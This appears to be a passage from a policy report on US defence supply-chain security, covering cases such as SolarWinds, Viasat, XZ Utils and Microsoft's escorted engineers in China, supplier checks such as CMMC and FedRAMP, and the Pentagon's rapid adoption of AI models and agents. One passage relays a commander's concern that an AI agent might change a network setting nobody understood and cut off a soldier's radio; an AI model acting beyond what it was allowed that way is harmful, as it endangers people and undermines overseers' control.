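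Federal agencies had not been managing these risks well. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) noted that none of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended practices for supply chains. After the breach, the federal government introduced new rules for software makers, and the Pentagon sped up its move to "zero trust", a way of designing networks on the assumption that intruders are already inside. Such a network repeatedly checks that every user, device and program is entitled to the access it requests, even after an administrator has approved it. This would limit the damage a subverted product could do, but less so for a program like Orion, which needs wide permissions to do its ordinary work.

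### Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe stopped working. They connected customers, including Ukraine's armed forces, to KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat said a month later that intruders had entered the network used to manage the modems and sent them management commands that left them unable to connect. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

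The weakness was the operator's continuing control over modems it had already supplied. Nobody had tampered with them before delivery, so inspecting them on arrival would have revealed nothing. An operator that can maintain thousands of modems remotely can also disable them, and so can anyone who gains the same access. The Pentagon later had a similar fear about Anthropic.

Viasat had bought the service from Eutelsat, a European satellite company, and a Eutelsat subsidiary still operated the ground network under a transitional arrangement. A Ukrainian officer with a Viasat modem therefore depended on the security of a company that may not have been named anywhere in the modem purchase.

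It is unclear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's defence. A senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the armed forces had relied mainly on other links and kept the satellite service in reserve. The effects outside Ukraine, where civilians used the same commercial service, are easier to count. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and a German manufacturer lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept turning.

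### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold whole counterfeit network devices, whereas the counterfeit chips that the Senate traced in 2011 reached the Navy inside other companies' products. Aksoy ran at least 19 companies and about 25 online shopfronts, through which he imported tens of thousands of old, used or low-grade devices from China and Hong Kong. Counterfeiters had altered the devices and packaged them as new Cisco equipment. The businesses took in more than $100 million. A federal judge sentenced Aksoy in May 2024 to six and a half years in prison, and he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to the Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024).

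Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in systems that supported the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter, the P-8 patrol aircraft and the B-52 bomber. Military investigators mentioned flight simulators for the F-15 and the P-8, and prosecutors did not say that any aircraft flew with a fake part. The devices often failed, which cost some customers tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody accused Aksoy of spying, but the counterfeiters had often added pirated software and unauthorised components, and buyers who had not noticed the false labels could not reliably vouch for the software.

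The authorities had known about these imports for years. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments on their way to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022. Cisco sent seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that the sales stop, and received forged documents in reply to at least two. Agents did not search Aksoy's warehouse until July 2021, when they seized 1,156 devices. By then the Pentagon's rules on counterfeit parts had been in force for seven years and had not kept this equipment off military bases. Customs inspection worked as intended, but each seizure stopped only one shipment, and military buyers kept dealing with Aksoy's companies.

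### A volunteer at XZ Utils

Armed forces get XZ Utils, a free compression program maintained by volunteers, as part of Linux, which is also built into other products. They do not buy it separately. One volunteer contributed to the project for about three years and gradually gained the powers of a maintainer, who decides which changes go into the official version. That person then inserted the backdoor discovered in 2024.

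The usual reviews would not have helped much. Many buyers ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, but Just Security points out that XZ Utils would have appeared there as a normal entry. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while working on something else, because it was overworking his computer. The altered version had by then reached mainly trial releases of Linux, so the harm was small. A few months later, the backdoor might have been on a very large number of machines, including military ones.

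XZ Utils counts as a compromised supplier because its developers were honest but had trusted somebody who meant harm. The term "supplier" fits loosely, since they were a few unpaid people who had no contract with any of the organisations that depended on them. The government had no company to exclude and nobody to send a security questionnaire.

Just Security proposes that officials who buy the most critical systems should check who controls the important components, which country's laws those people live under and whether a foreign government might influence them. The proposal is sensible, but its own examples show how hard it would be to apply. Easyjson, a widely used programming library, drew attention in 2025 because of its links to engineers at VK, a Russian company whose chief executive is under American sanctions, but nobody found anything malicious in it. The XZ volunteer used a name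 that appears to be invented, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it. A review of affiliations would have flagged Easyjson and might easily have missed the threat in XZ.

### Hezbollah's pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. They belonged to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, which had switched to them because it feared Israel was tracking its members' phones. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

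The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a genuine Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said it had only licensed its name and that the pagers came from BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest. The Hungarian government said BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary. Intelligence officers told reporters that BAC was an Israeli front. BAC had been registered in Hungary for only about two years.

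Hezbollah had thus bought a familiar brand without establishing who was selling it. The brand belonged to a real company, which said the licence was real too, so checking the name on the casing would have revealed nothing wrong. Crypto AG's customers had made a similar mistake. Hezbollah was admittedly in a weak position to ask questions, because many governments treat it as a terrorist organisation and it cannot buy openly from most manufacturers. An ordinary defence ministry can ask for ownership records and visit a factory, but when goods arrive through several tiers of dealers, even the Pentagon may know no more about who supplied them than Hezbollah did.

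### Support from China for the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping Microsoft maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at impact levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive grades below classified, including material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft's products had passed the Pentagon's reviews, and nobody disputed who had made them.

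The Pentagon lets only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents handle such data. Microsoft's engineers are spread around the world, so the company arranged for "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to enter commands into the system for them. The engineer explained the task and supplied the commands. Formally the engineer had no access, but the safeguard depended on the escort understanding the commands, and many did not. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. One contractor advertised for escorts at a starting wage of $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but listing technical skill only as desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with staff in China.

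The arrangement began as a compromise over money. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, recalled that Pentagon officials had asked who would be working on the cloud and had raised the idea of hiring Americans. Crowley thought this would make the cloud too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Government guidance already required anyone escorting repair staff inside government buildings to be technically qualified, but many of Microsoft's escorts were not.

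Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' systems, that it trained the escorts, and that automated code reviews and an internal approval process gave further protection. A former engineer who had worked on the scheme conceded that an escort would not recognise a harmful program with an innocent name, but said such a program could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no evidence that any of the engineers in China had done harm, but it found that people involved in the work, including one of Microsoft's cybersecurity leaders, had warned the company about the risk.

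Accounts differ on what the Pentagon knew. Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the 125-page plan explains that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" when they need access, but it does not mention China or foreign engineers. DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts and called the affair a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". That description is probably too kind to both sides, because the plan's wording covered the engineers in China without revealing them, and a reviewer would have found out about them by asking who the unscreened personnel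 were.

Another opportunity came in 2024, when Tom Schiller, who had worked briefly for one of the escort contractors, complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three others, decided it was a matter for DISA's managers, referred it to them and closed the case. When ProPublica asked DISA about digital escorts in 2025, the agency's spokesman could not at first find anyone who had heard of them.

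An outside firm, Kratos, had also assessed Microsoft's security. Companies that sell cloud services to the government hire and pay their own assessors. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company had documented its controls accurately, and it firmly denied a former Microsoft employee's charge that customers pay for the result they want. Even an honest assessor with that job could confirm that escorts existed, as the plan described, without asking where the people they escorted were located.

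Within days of the report, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a two-week review. Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work.

A memorandum of 18 July directed senior officials to secure all the Pentagon's information technology against supply chain attacks, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* (2025). On 27 August Hegseth announced that Chinese nationals could no longer support the Pentagon's cloud, MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon also sent Microsoft a letter of concern, which is milder than the notice that can lead to losing a contract. It ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything into the code, according to ProPublica.

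New rules in September limited work on the Pentagon's cloud to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required their escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Cloud companies must also keep logs that identify the worker and the escort, give their countries of origin and record the commands, ProPublica reported. In December Congress put the ban into law. The law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and applies to both direct and indirect access. By June 2026, and then annually for three years, the defence secretary must brief Congress on how well the controls work, according to ProPublica.

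Published accounts differ on whom the law excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens. An engineer with Chinese citizenship who lives in Seattle would be excluded only under the second reading.

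The rule on qualified escorts addresses the actual weakness, and the logs should make it easier to reconstruct what someone did. The ban on particular countries is simpler to enforce but covers less, since Microsoft also has engineers in India and the European Union. Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to the Pentagon's systems, but the department said in August that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk. The department did not answer when ProPublica asked in December what had become of its investigation and the audit. In March 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General began a separate inquiry that Congress had required, the *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026).

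None of these measures changed who pays the assessor, and a reviewer who finds a gap does not always stop a product from being approved. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, found that federal evaluators had complained in 2024 about the security documents for another large Microsoft cloud product. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers. The government approved the product even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security.

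### The six cases compared

Two of the cases do not fit well into the division between hostile and compromised suppliers. Aksoy cheated the buyers, but no one has shown that he wanted to damage their networks. Microsoft's support arrangement created an opening for Chinese intelligence, though there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

| Case | Kind of access | Supplier | What revealed it |
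|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Update | Compromised | A customer investigating a break-in on its own network |
| Viasat, 2022 | Operator's control of delivered equipment | Compromised | The attack itself |
| Counterfeit Cisco equipment, sentence in 2024 | Product | Dishonest, for money | Customs inspections, years before the sales stopped |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Component inside other products | Compromised by one of its maintainers | Chance |
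| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Product | Hostile | The attack itself |
| Microsoft's engineers in China, 2025 | Support staff | Exposed to compromise, no known harm | Journalists, after official reviews had passed it |

Customs inspection is the only required check in the last column that caught anything, and it was a check on imports, unrelated to the military's decision to buy. These six cases cannot show how often procurement checks fail, because attacks that the checks prevent seldom become public. The cases do include three honest suppliers that did not know what was wrong with their own products or networks.

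## The security checks that defence suppliers must pass today

Most of the checks that an American defence supplier faces in December 2026 grew out of cases like these. They concern who owns and runs the company, how it guards the government's information, what its product contains, and whether the finished system may run on a government network. Few suppliers face all of them, because the checks depend on what information the company will see and what it sells.

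### Who owns and runs the supplier

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants the clearance and oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for particular work, because a company cannot apply for itself. The company then declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income on a standard form, and its senior executives go through background investigations.

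Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a supplier. If the foreign stake is small, DCSA may accept a board resolution that bars the owner from classified information. If the owner controls the company, DCSA may require the owner to give up nearly all say in its affairs and let American citizens with security clearances run it. The review examines who could give the company orders, which was also Congress's concern about Kaspersky and Huawei.

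The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) relies heavily on what a company declares on a form when it checks who owns a supplier. Owners may try to stay hidden, as Crypto AG's did when they tried to keep their names off any document. DCSA does look beyond the form. It told GovCIO Media & Research, for *Pentagon Using AI to Protect Supply Chains*, that it uses AI tools and data from commercial aggregators to look for relationships it might otherwise miss, and that it was reassessing how it examines contractors, both at the start and afterwards.

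Once a company has its clearance, DCSA's staff should review each site every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2025 they carried out just over 4,600 reviews. At that pace, reviewing all of the more than 12,500 cleared sites would take more than two and a half years. Many sites hold no classified material and probably need less attention, but the shortfall is still large. DCSA had 479 people for this work and spent $163 million on it, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year on vetting individuals.

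The reviews find problems. DCSA recorded 815 security violations that year, such as classified files turning up on unclassified computers, and more than 1,000 weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff. In every one, participants complained that a national centre created in 2019 to take some of their workload had too few people and did little to reduce risk. These staff have a stake in the matter because the centre took over part of their job, but DCSA admitted that it had never fully assessed the centre and accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

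These checks concern access to secrets, so a company whose program runs on a secret network may not need a clearance if its own staff never see what is on that network. Congress narrowed this gap in December 2019, when it extended the review of foreign ownership to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The law exempts commercial products unless a senior official decides that a particular contract is risky. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency added 76 people in 2025 and assigned 42 of them to headquarters, partly to handle the wider vetting that Congress had ordered.

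### How the supplier guards government information

The security requirements are older than the scheme for checking them. Since 2016, companies have had to apply 15 basic measures to federal contract information, which is unpublished material about a contract. The Pentagon requires 110 measures for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings. These measures come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard NIST SP 800-171 and include encrypting data, limiting who can log in, recording activity and repairing known flaws. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to apply them and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours.

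In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying these measures consistently. CMMC, the certification scheme that the Pentagon began designing that year, was therefore mainly a way to find out whether companies were doing what they had already promised to do. It now has three levels in place of the original five, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out:

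- Level 1 is for companies with federal contract information. They assess themselves against the 15 measures every year.
- Level 2 is for companies with controlled unclassified information. They have to meet the 110 measures. If the information is defence-related, the scheme calls for an outside assessor every three years; otherwise the company assesses itself every three years. In both cases it confirms each year that it still complies.
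- Level 3 is for the most critical unclassified information. It adds 24 measures against skilled and persistent intruders, and the Pentagon's own assessors examine the company every three years.

The U.S. Department of Defense expected about 37 percent of its suppliers to need level 2, nearly all of them with an outside assessor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Those outside assessments were due to become a condition of many new contracts on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the department suspended them and every later stage of the scheme.

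Only the first phase of CMMC, which began in November 2025, is now in force. Contracting officers may ask only for self-assessment at level 1 or level 2 (Morgan Lewis, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain*, 2026). They must also remove higher requirements from contracts that already contain them (Pillsbury, *DoD CMMC Phase II*, 2026). Contractors must still follow the 110 security measures, and the Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected companies, but most suppliers are once again checked only through self-assessment.

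A company that gives a false account of its security can face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The government does enforce the law, but enforcement can be slow. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

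The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason for the suspension. It had estimated that outside assessment would cost each of some 76,000 businesses about $105,000 to $118,000, and small firms make up roughly three-quarters of its suppliers. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also acknowledged in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that there were too few assessors for the November deadline. ExecutiveGov counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025, so each would have had to assess more than 800 companies every three years.

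In March, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that issuing waivers to deal with one could defeat the purpose of the scheme. The Pentagon agreed to make a plan, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The suspension, which came four months after the warning, in effect gave everyone a waiver.

Davies also argues that CMMC measured the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, because a certificate describes one moment and threats change constantly. She added that the scheme did nothing for the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that more than half of some 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. Most respondents would have had to pay under the scheme, so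 this support is not surprising.

It is fair to criticise certificates for describing only one moment, but self-assessments have the same flaw, and companies mark their own. The suspension removed the outside assessor without fixing the reliance on one-time checks. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who held Davies' post before her, argued against loosening the standard. A task force had 60 days to review the scheme, and by late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

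DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) concluded that the department had failed to authorise outside assessors properly. The auditors examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023, each of which should have met 12 requirements, MeriTalk reported. Two of the 11 had been authorised without a signed code of professional conduct, according to ExecutiveGov, and nobody had verified some of the professional certifications. These faults in the paperwork do not prove that any assessor did bad work, but they do mean that the body responsible for vetting the assessors had not always made the required checks. DoD OIG still lists as open its recommendation to confirm that each firm's head of quality control has the required certificate.

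Even in full force, CMMC would leave out many AI suppliers. Its purpose, according to the proposed contract rule in the Federal Register (2024), is "enhancing the protection of unclassified information", and it covers the systems that hold such information, so the assessment leaves out any other computers a company uses to train its models. Subcontractors need a certificate only if they handle the information themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026). A firm that sells training data to a model maker would rarely need one.

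Contracts are exempt altogether if they are solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which are goods that a company sells in quantity to the public and supplies to the government unchanged. The exemption depends on what the seller will learn about the buyer. It makes sense for office chairs, and even for a word processor, because the maker learns nothing sensitive by selling one more copy. However, it does not consider what the product could do once installed. A commercial AI model delivered unaltered could be exempt, while a version adapted for the military would not be.

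### What is in the product

American law controls what a product contains mainly by banning technology from named companies. The bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE remain in force, and in December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The first exclusion order under the 2018 law to become public did so in September 2025. The Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis, a maker of backup and security software based in Switzerland.

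Contractors must state in their bids whether they supply or use forbidden equipment. They must first make a reasonable inquiry, which means reviewing the information they already have; they need not hire an auditor or take anything apart. Since December 2023 they have also had to check a federal website every three months for new exclusion orders and report any forbidden product they discover. These checks work when a product's maker is known and its seller is honest. They are harder to rely on when the prime contractor itself does not know what is in parts made several tiers below it, as GAO found with the F-35.

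After the SolarWinds breach, the government tried to learn more about how companies make software. President Biden's order of May 2021 led to two new kinds of evidence. A software bill of materials lists a program's components. An attestation is a form on which a software company's executive declares that the company follows specified practices, such as keeping the systems on which it builds programs separate and protected. These practices address roughly the weakness that the intruders had used to get into SolarWinds's Orion software. Agencies began collecting the forms in 2024, but nobody routinely verified them.

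President Biden tried to fix that in January 2025 with an order that would have required companies to submit proof with the form and CISA to check it. President Trump cancelled that part in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the general requirement for the forms, saying it had become a burdensome compliance exercise. Each agency now decides for itself whether to ask for an attestation or a list of components.

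A signed form is weak evidence of a supplier's security, so losing the common form matters less than it may appear. SolarWinds could probably have signed one in good faith in the spring of 2020. But the order that Trump cancelled would have added the verification that the forms lacked. Agencies now have no common form, and nobody has the job of checking suppliers' answers.

### Whether the system may run

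Before any system runs on a Pentagon network, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate under a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The program office grades the system by the harm a failure would cause, picks security controls from a government catalogue, puts them in place and has an assessor examine them. The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of remaining weaknesses, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. An authorisation usually lasts up to three years, or has no fixed end if the office monitors the system continuously.

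This is the broadest of the checks. Besides reading documents, assessors scan for known flaws, look at the settings and may try to break in. They are testing whether the system resists outsiders and has the controls that the plan describes. An assessor can confirm that a logistics program encrypts its records and rejects wrong passwords without checking whether its advice on fuel is right.

Cloud services go through more steps. FedRAMP, the government-wide scheme for cloud security, relies on an assessment that the cloud company pays for, followed by another each year and regular scans in between. DISA then adds requirements according to the impact level, which runs from 2, for low-sensitivity information, to 6. Other officials can reuse the results, which saves much repeated work but also spreads any mistake. The plan that mentioned Microsoft's escorts without mentioning China had been through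 this process.

Hardly anyone in the Pentagon defends the framework as it stands, mostly because it is slow, and the department has begun three attempts to change it. In spring 2025 Arrington launched the Software Fast Track. Developers would submit an outside assessor's findings and a list of components, and AI tools would help officials review the file and approve the software quickly. In June the Pentagon asked companies for ideas on "modernizing the Risk Management Framework" (Friedman, 2025, *Pentagon issues request for information to get feedback*). In September it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which follows a system through design, building, testing, connection to the network and daily use, and is supposed to replace periodic paperwork with automated monitoring.

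The move toward continuous monitoring is sensible, because SolarWinds' customers approved a sound product and received a compromised one months later, and only continuous monitoring had much chance of catching that. The Fast Track is harder to judge because it depends on lists of components and outside assessors, and the government has since made the lists optional for agencies and suspended the use of outside assessors for CMMC. If decisions are made faster but with less evidence, the only effect would be to let products in sooner.

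| Check | Evidence | Renewal | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and foreign ownership | Company's declarations, background investigations, site visits | Review every 12 or 18 months in principle | The company |
| CMMC, as now in force | Company's own assessment | Yearly at level 1; every three years at level 2, with a yearly confirmation | The company's account of its own network |
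| Bans and exclusion orders | Contractor's statements after a reasonable inquiry | With new bids; lists of orders every three months | Paperwork about the product |
| Component lists and attestations | Developer's list or signed form | As each agency decides | Paperwork about the product |
| FedRAMP and impact levels | Report by an assessor the company pays, scans | Yearly, with scans between | The service's defences and their documentation |
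| Authorisation to operate | Security plan, assessor's tests, list of known weaknesses | Up to three years, or continuous monitoring | The system's defences |

### Tests under realistic conditions

Operational testing checks whether a product would work as intended for tired soldiers facing a clever enemy. Each service has its own testers, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their work. Congress created the director's office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge weapons they badly wanted. The office approves the test plans for the largest programmes and reports the results to Congress and the defence secretary. It also supports teams that attack military networks as a foreign intruder would.

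In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its use of contractors, who had done much of the technical analysis. He said the office duplicated others' work and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services' testers kept their jobs, so the number of tests need not fall by half, but the cut left fewer people who could tell a service that its test had been too easy.

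That group mattered more for AI than its size suggests. Testing a radio against a specification is routine, and a military service can do it well alone. A planning assistant has no agreed specification, so someone has to decide what counts as a hard enough test, preferably someone who is not under pressure to get the assistant delivered quickly. Many AI purchases would not have reached the office anyway, because it concentrates on large programmes, which software subscriptions seldom are.

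### The networks behind the checks

When approving a new program, an authorising official may count protections the network already has, such as login controls and monitoring for intruders, on the assumption that they work. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs DISA and commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, cast doubt on that assumption at the same September conference. He said that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems", according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026).

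Stanton said that previously unknown flaws were turning up about ten times as often as before. Defenders used to concentrate on the critical flaws, but an attacker with AI can now combine several that look trivial to do serious harm. A file that lists a dozen minor weaknesses as acceptable may therefore no longer be correct, even if it was when the official signed it.

He was talking mostly about attackers from outside, and a general asking for money and discipline has a reason to stress the dangers, but he is responsible for the networks he was criticising. He was also wary of agents on his own side. He said that if an agent changed a setting nobody understood, it might cut off an infantryman's radio in the middle of a fight, and that he would not let anyone run an agent on his network without knowing what it was doing. That standard is stricter than anything in the formal checks, but it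 depends on one commander's judgement.

### Britain and Canada

Britain has been moving towards outside certification while the Pentagon moves away from it. British defence suppliers used to answer a questionnaire about their own security for each contract. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence launched Defence Cyber Certification with IASME, the company that runs Cyber Essentials, a national certificate for basic precautions. Its four levels, from 0 to 3, match the risk that officials assign to a contract. Independent certifiers examine the company, and a certificate lasts three years with a yearly check. The scheme began as voluntary and, like CMMC, certifies a company's defences rather than what the company sells.

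Britain also has a newer power to exclude suppliers under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. A minister can put a company on a public debarment list if it threatens national security, and can limit the ban to particular kinds of contract. A company could therefore be barred from supplying cameras to military bases but still sell them to swimming pools. The company normally receives notice and can challenge the decision in the High Court, though the minister may withhold sensitive details. The American powers let officials keep more secret, but a public list lets small contractors check which companies to avoid.

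In March 2025 Canada began to introduce the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification, which copies the American design. It has three levels and uses a Canadian version of the NIST standard. Companies assess themselves at the first level, accredited outside assessors do so at the second, and the Department of National Defence does so at the third. Canadian officials wanted firms to be able to work for both governments without paying for two assessments. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the part of its scheme that a Canadian certificate was meant to match.

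## General-purpose AI models on military networks, 2024 to 2026

Language models, which are AI systems that answer questions and carry out instructions in ordinary language, reached America's classified systems inside another company's product. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on Palantir's platform, which ran in Amazon's cloud and was already approved for data up to secret. Claude was available for secret work about half a year before the government approved Claude itself, in June 2025, for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data.

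There is no sign that anyone broke a rule. Officials approve whole systems. A contractor can add another company's model to an approved system much as it adds any other component, subject to any tests the buyer requires. A model can therefore be in use before the checks on its maker are finished.

### How Anthropic passed the checks

Anthropic's vetting is unusually well documented because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted it in an August 2026 order, after the Pentagon tried to exclude the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, gave Claude the highest approval a cloud service can get for unclassified information, clearing it under FedRAMP at the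 High level and for impact levels 4 and 5.

In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude Gov, a version for government users, to all three branches of government. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March. The Pentagon's files record no supply chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026, after the two had fallen out over limits on how the military could use the model.

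Neither the clearance nor FedRAMP covered what Claude had learned in training or how it would behave. Officials left those questions to the tests before each deployment. The clearance took the longest and had the least to do with the product, since it stays with the company even though an AI company may replace its best model several times in 18 months. Nobody has shown that Anthropic misled the examiners, so its case is useful for judging how long the checks take and what they cover, but offers little evidence of how well they would work on a company that lied.

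### From four contracts to 1.7 million users

The agreement with Anthropic was one of four that the Pentagon announced in 2025. The others went to OpenAI, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, and each was worth up to $200 million (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That figure was a ceiling on spending over the life of a contract, and the Pentagon did not have to reach it.

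Most military staff encountered the models through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025. The first model there was Google's Gemini, for unclassified work only, according to Google's own account in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced ChatGPT and Grok for the site on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. Claude is not on the site because talks about adding it, which began in autumn 2025, turned into the dispute over limits on its use.

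At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using general-purpose AI tools when the second Trump administration began. By the time he spoke, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A day later, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the site, so the two officials either counted differently or used figures from different dates. The second explanation is likely, since the Pentagon had already given the 1.7 million total in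 August. On either count, more than half the workforce has used the site.

Staff have also been building their own AI agents. On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets non-programmers set up an agent for a particular task. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected a handful of agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, reports that users built more than 40,000 in the first week and have since deployed over half a million. Google has an interest in a large number, but the U.S. Department of Defense itself counted "hundreds of thousands" in the site's first six months.

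Most of these agents probably get little use. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by mid-April staff had built 103,000 of them and used them in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is an average of about 11 sessions per agent. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, so many others must have had only a few. All of the agents run on unclassified networks.

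The number of agents is still a problem for security officials, because an authorisation to operate covers the site and the models on it, and no assessor could examine half a million small tools that staff made for themselves. A badly built one might send a draft to the wrong office, or summarise a contract and omit the clause that mattered. In September, after the agents had spread, Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating them and how to map the work they do. His main worry about AI "getting put into everything" was a shortage of computing capacity.

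### Why the Pentagon chose speed

In a six-page strategy issued on 9 January, Hegseth explained why the military was hurrying to adopt AI (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future. He argued that American companies were improving their models so quickly that a force using models "months or years old" would fall behind. He wrote that the United States had advantages no rival could copy, including its companies' capital and computing power and two decades of combat data, but that these counted for little if soldiers could not use them. He also argued that people learn what a tool is good for by using it, so a military that starts early improves faster.

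In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He does not define alignment. In AI research, it means getting a model to pursue the goals that people intend for it, so he may be telling commanders to put up with models that do not reliably do what anyone wants. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices. Either meaning would fit the surrounding paragraph, which is about cycle times and adoption rates. He gives no estimate of the risks on either side.

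Hegseth wanted suppliers' newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". A supplier that wanted longer to test a military version would therefore be at a disadvantage. He listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It could not waive Congress's ban on Chinese support staff, for example, but it could probably waive much of the procedure for authorising systems, which is largely the department's own policy.

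Future funding for an AI system is to depend mainly on how much people use it and how much it helps their mission. An office that runs such a system therefore has more reason to publicize its number of users than the flaws it has found.

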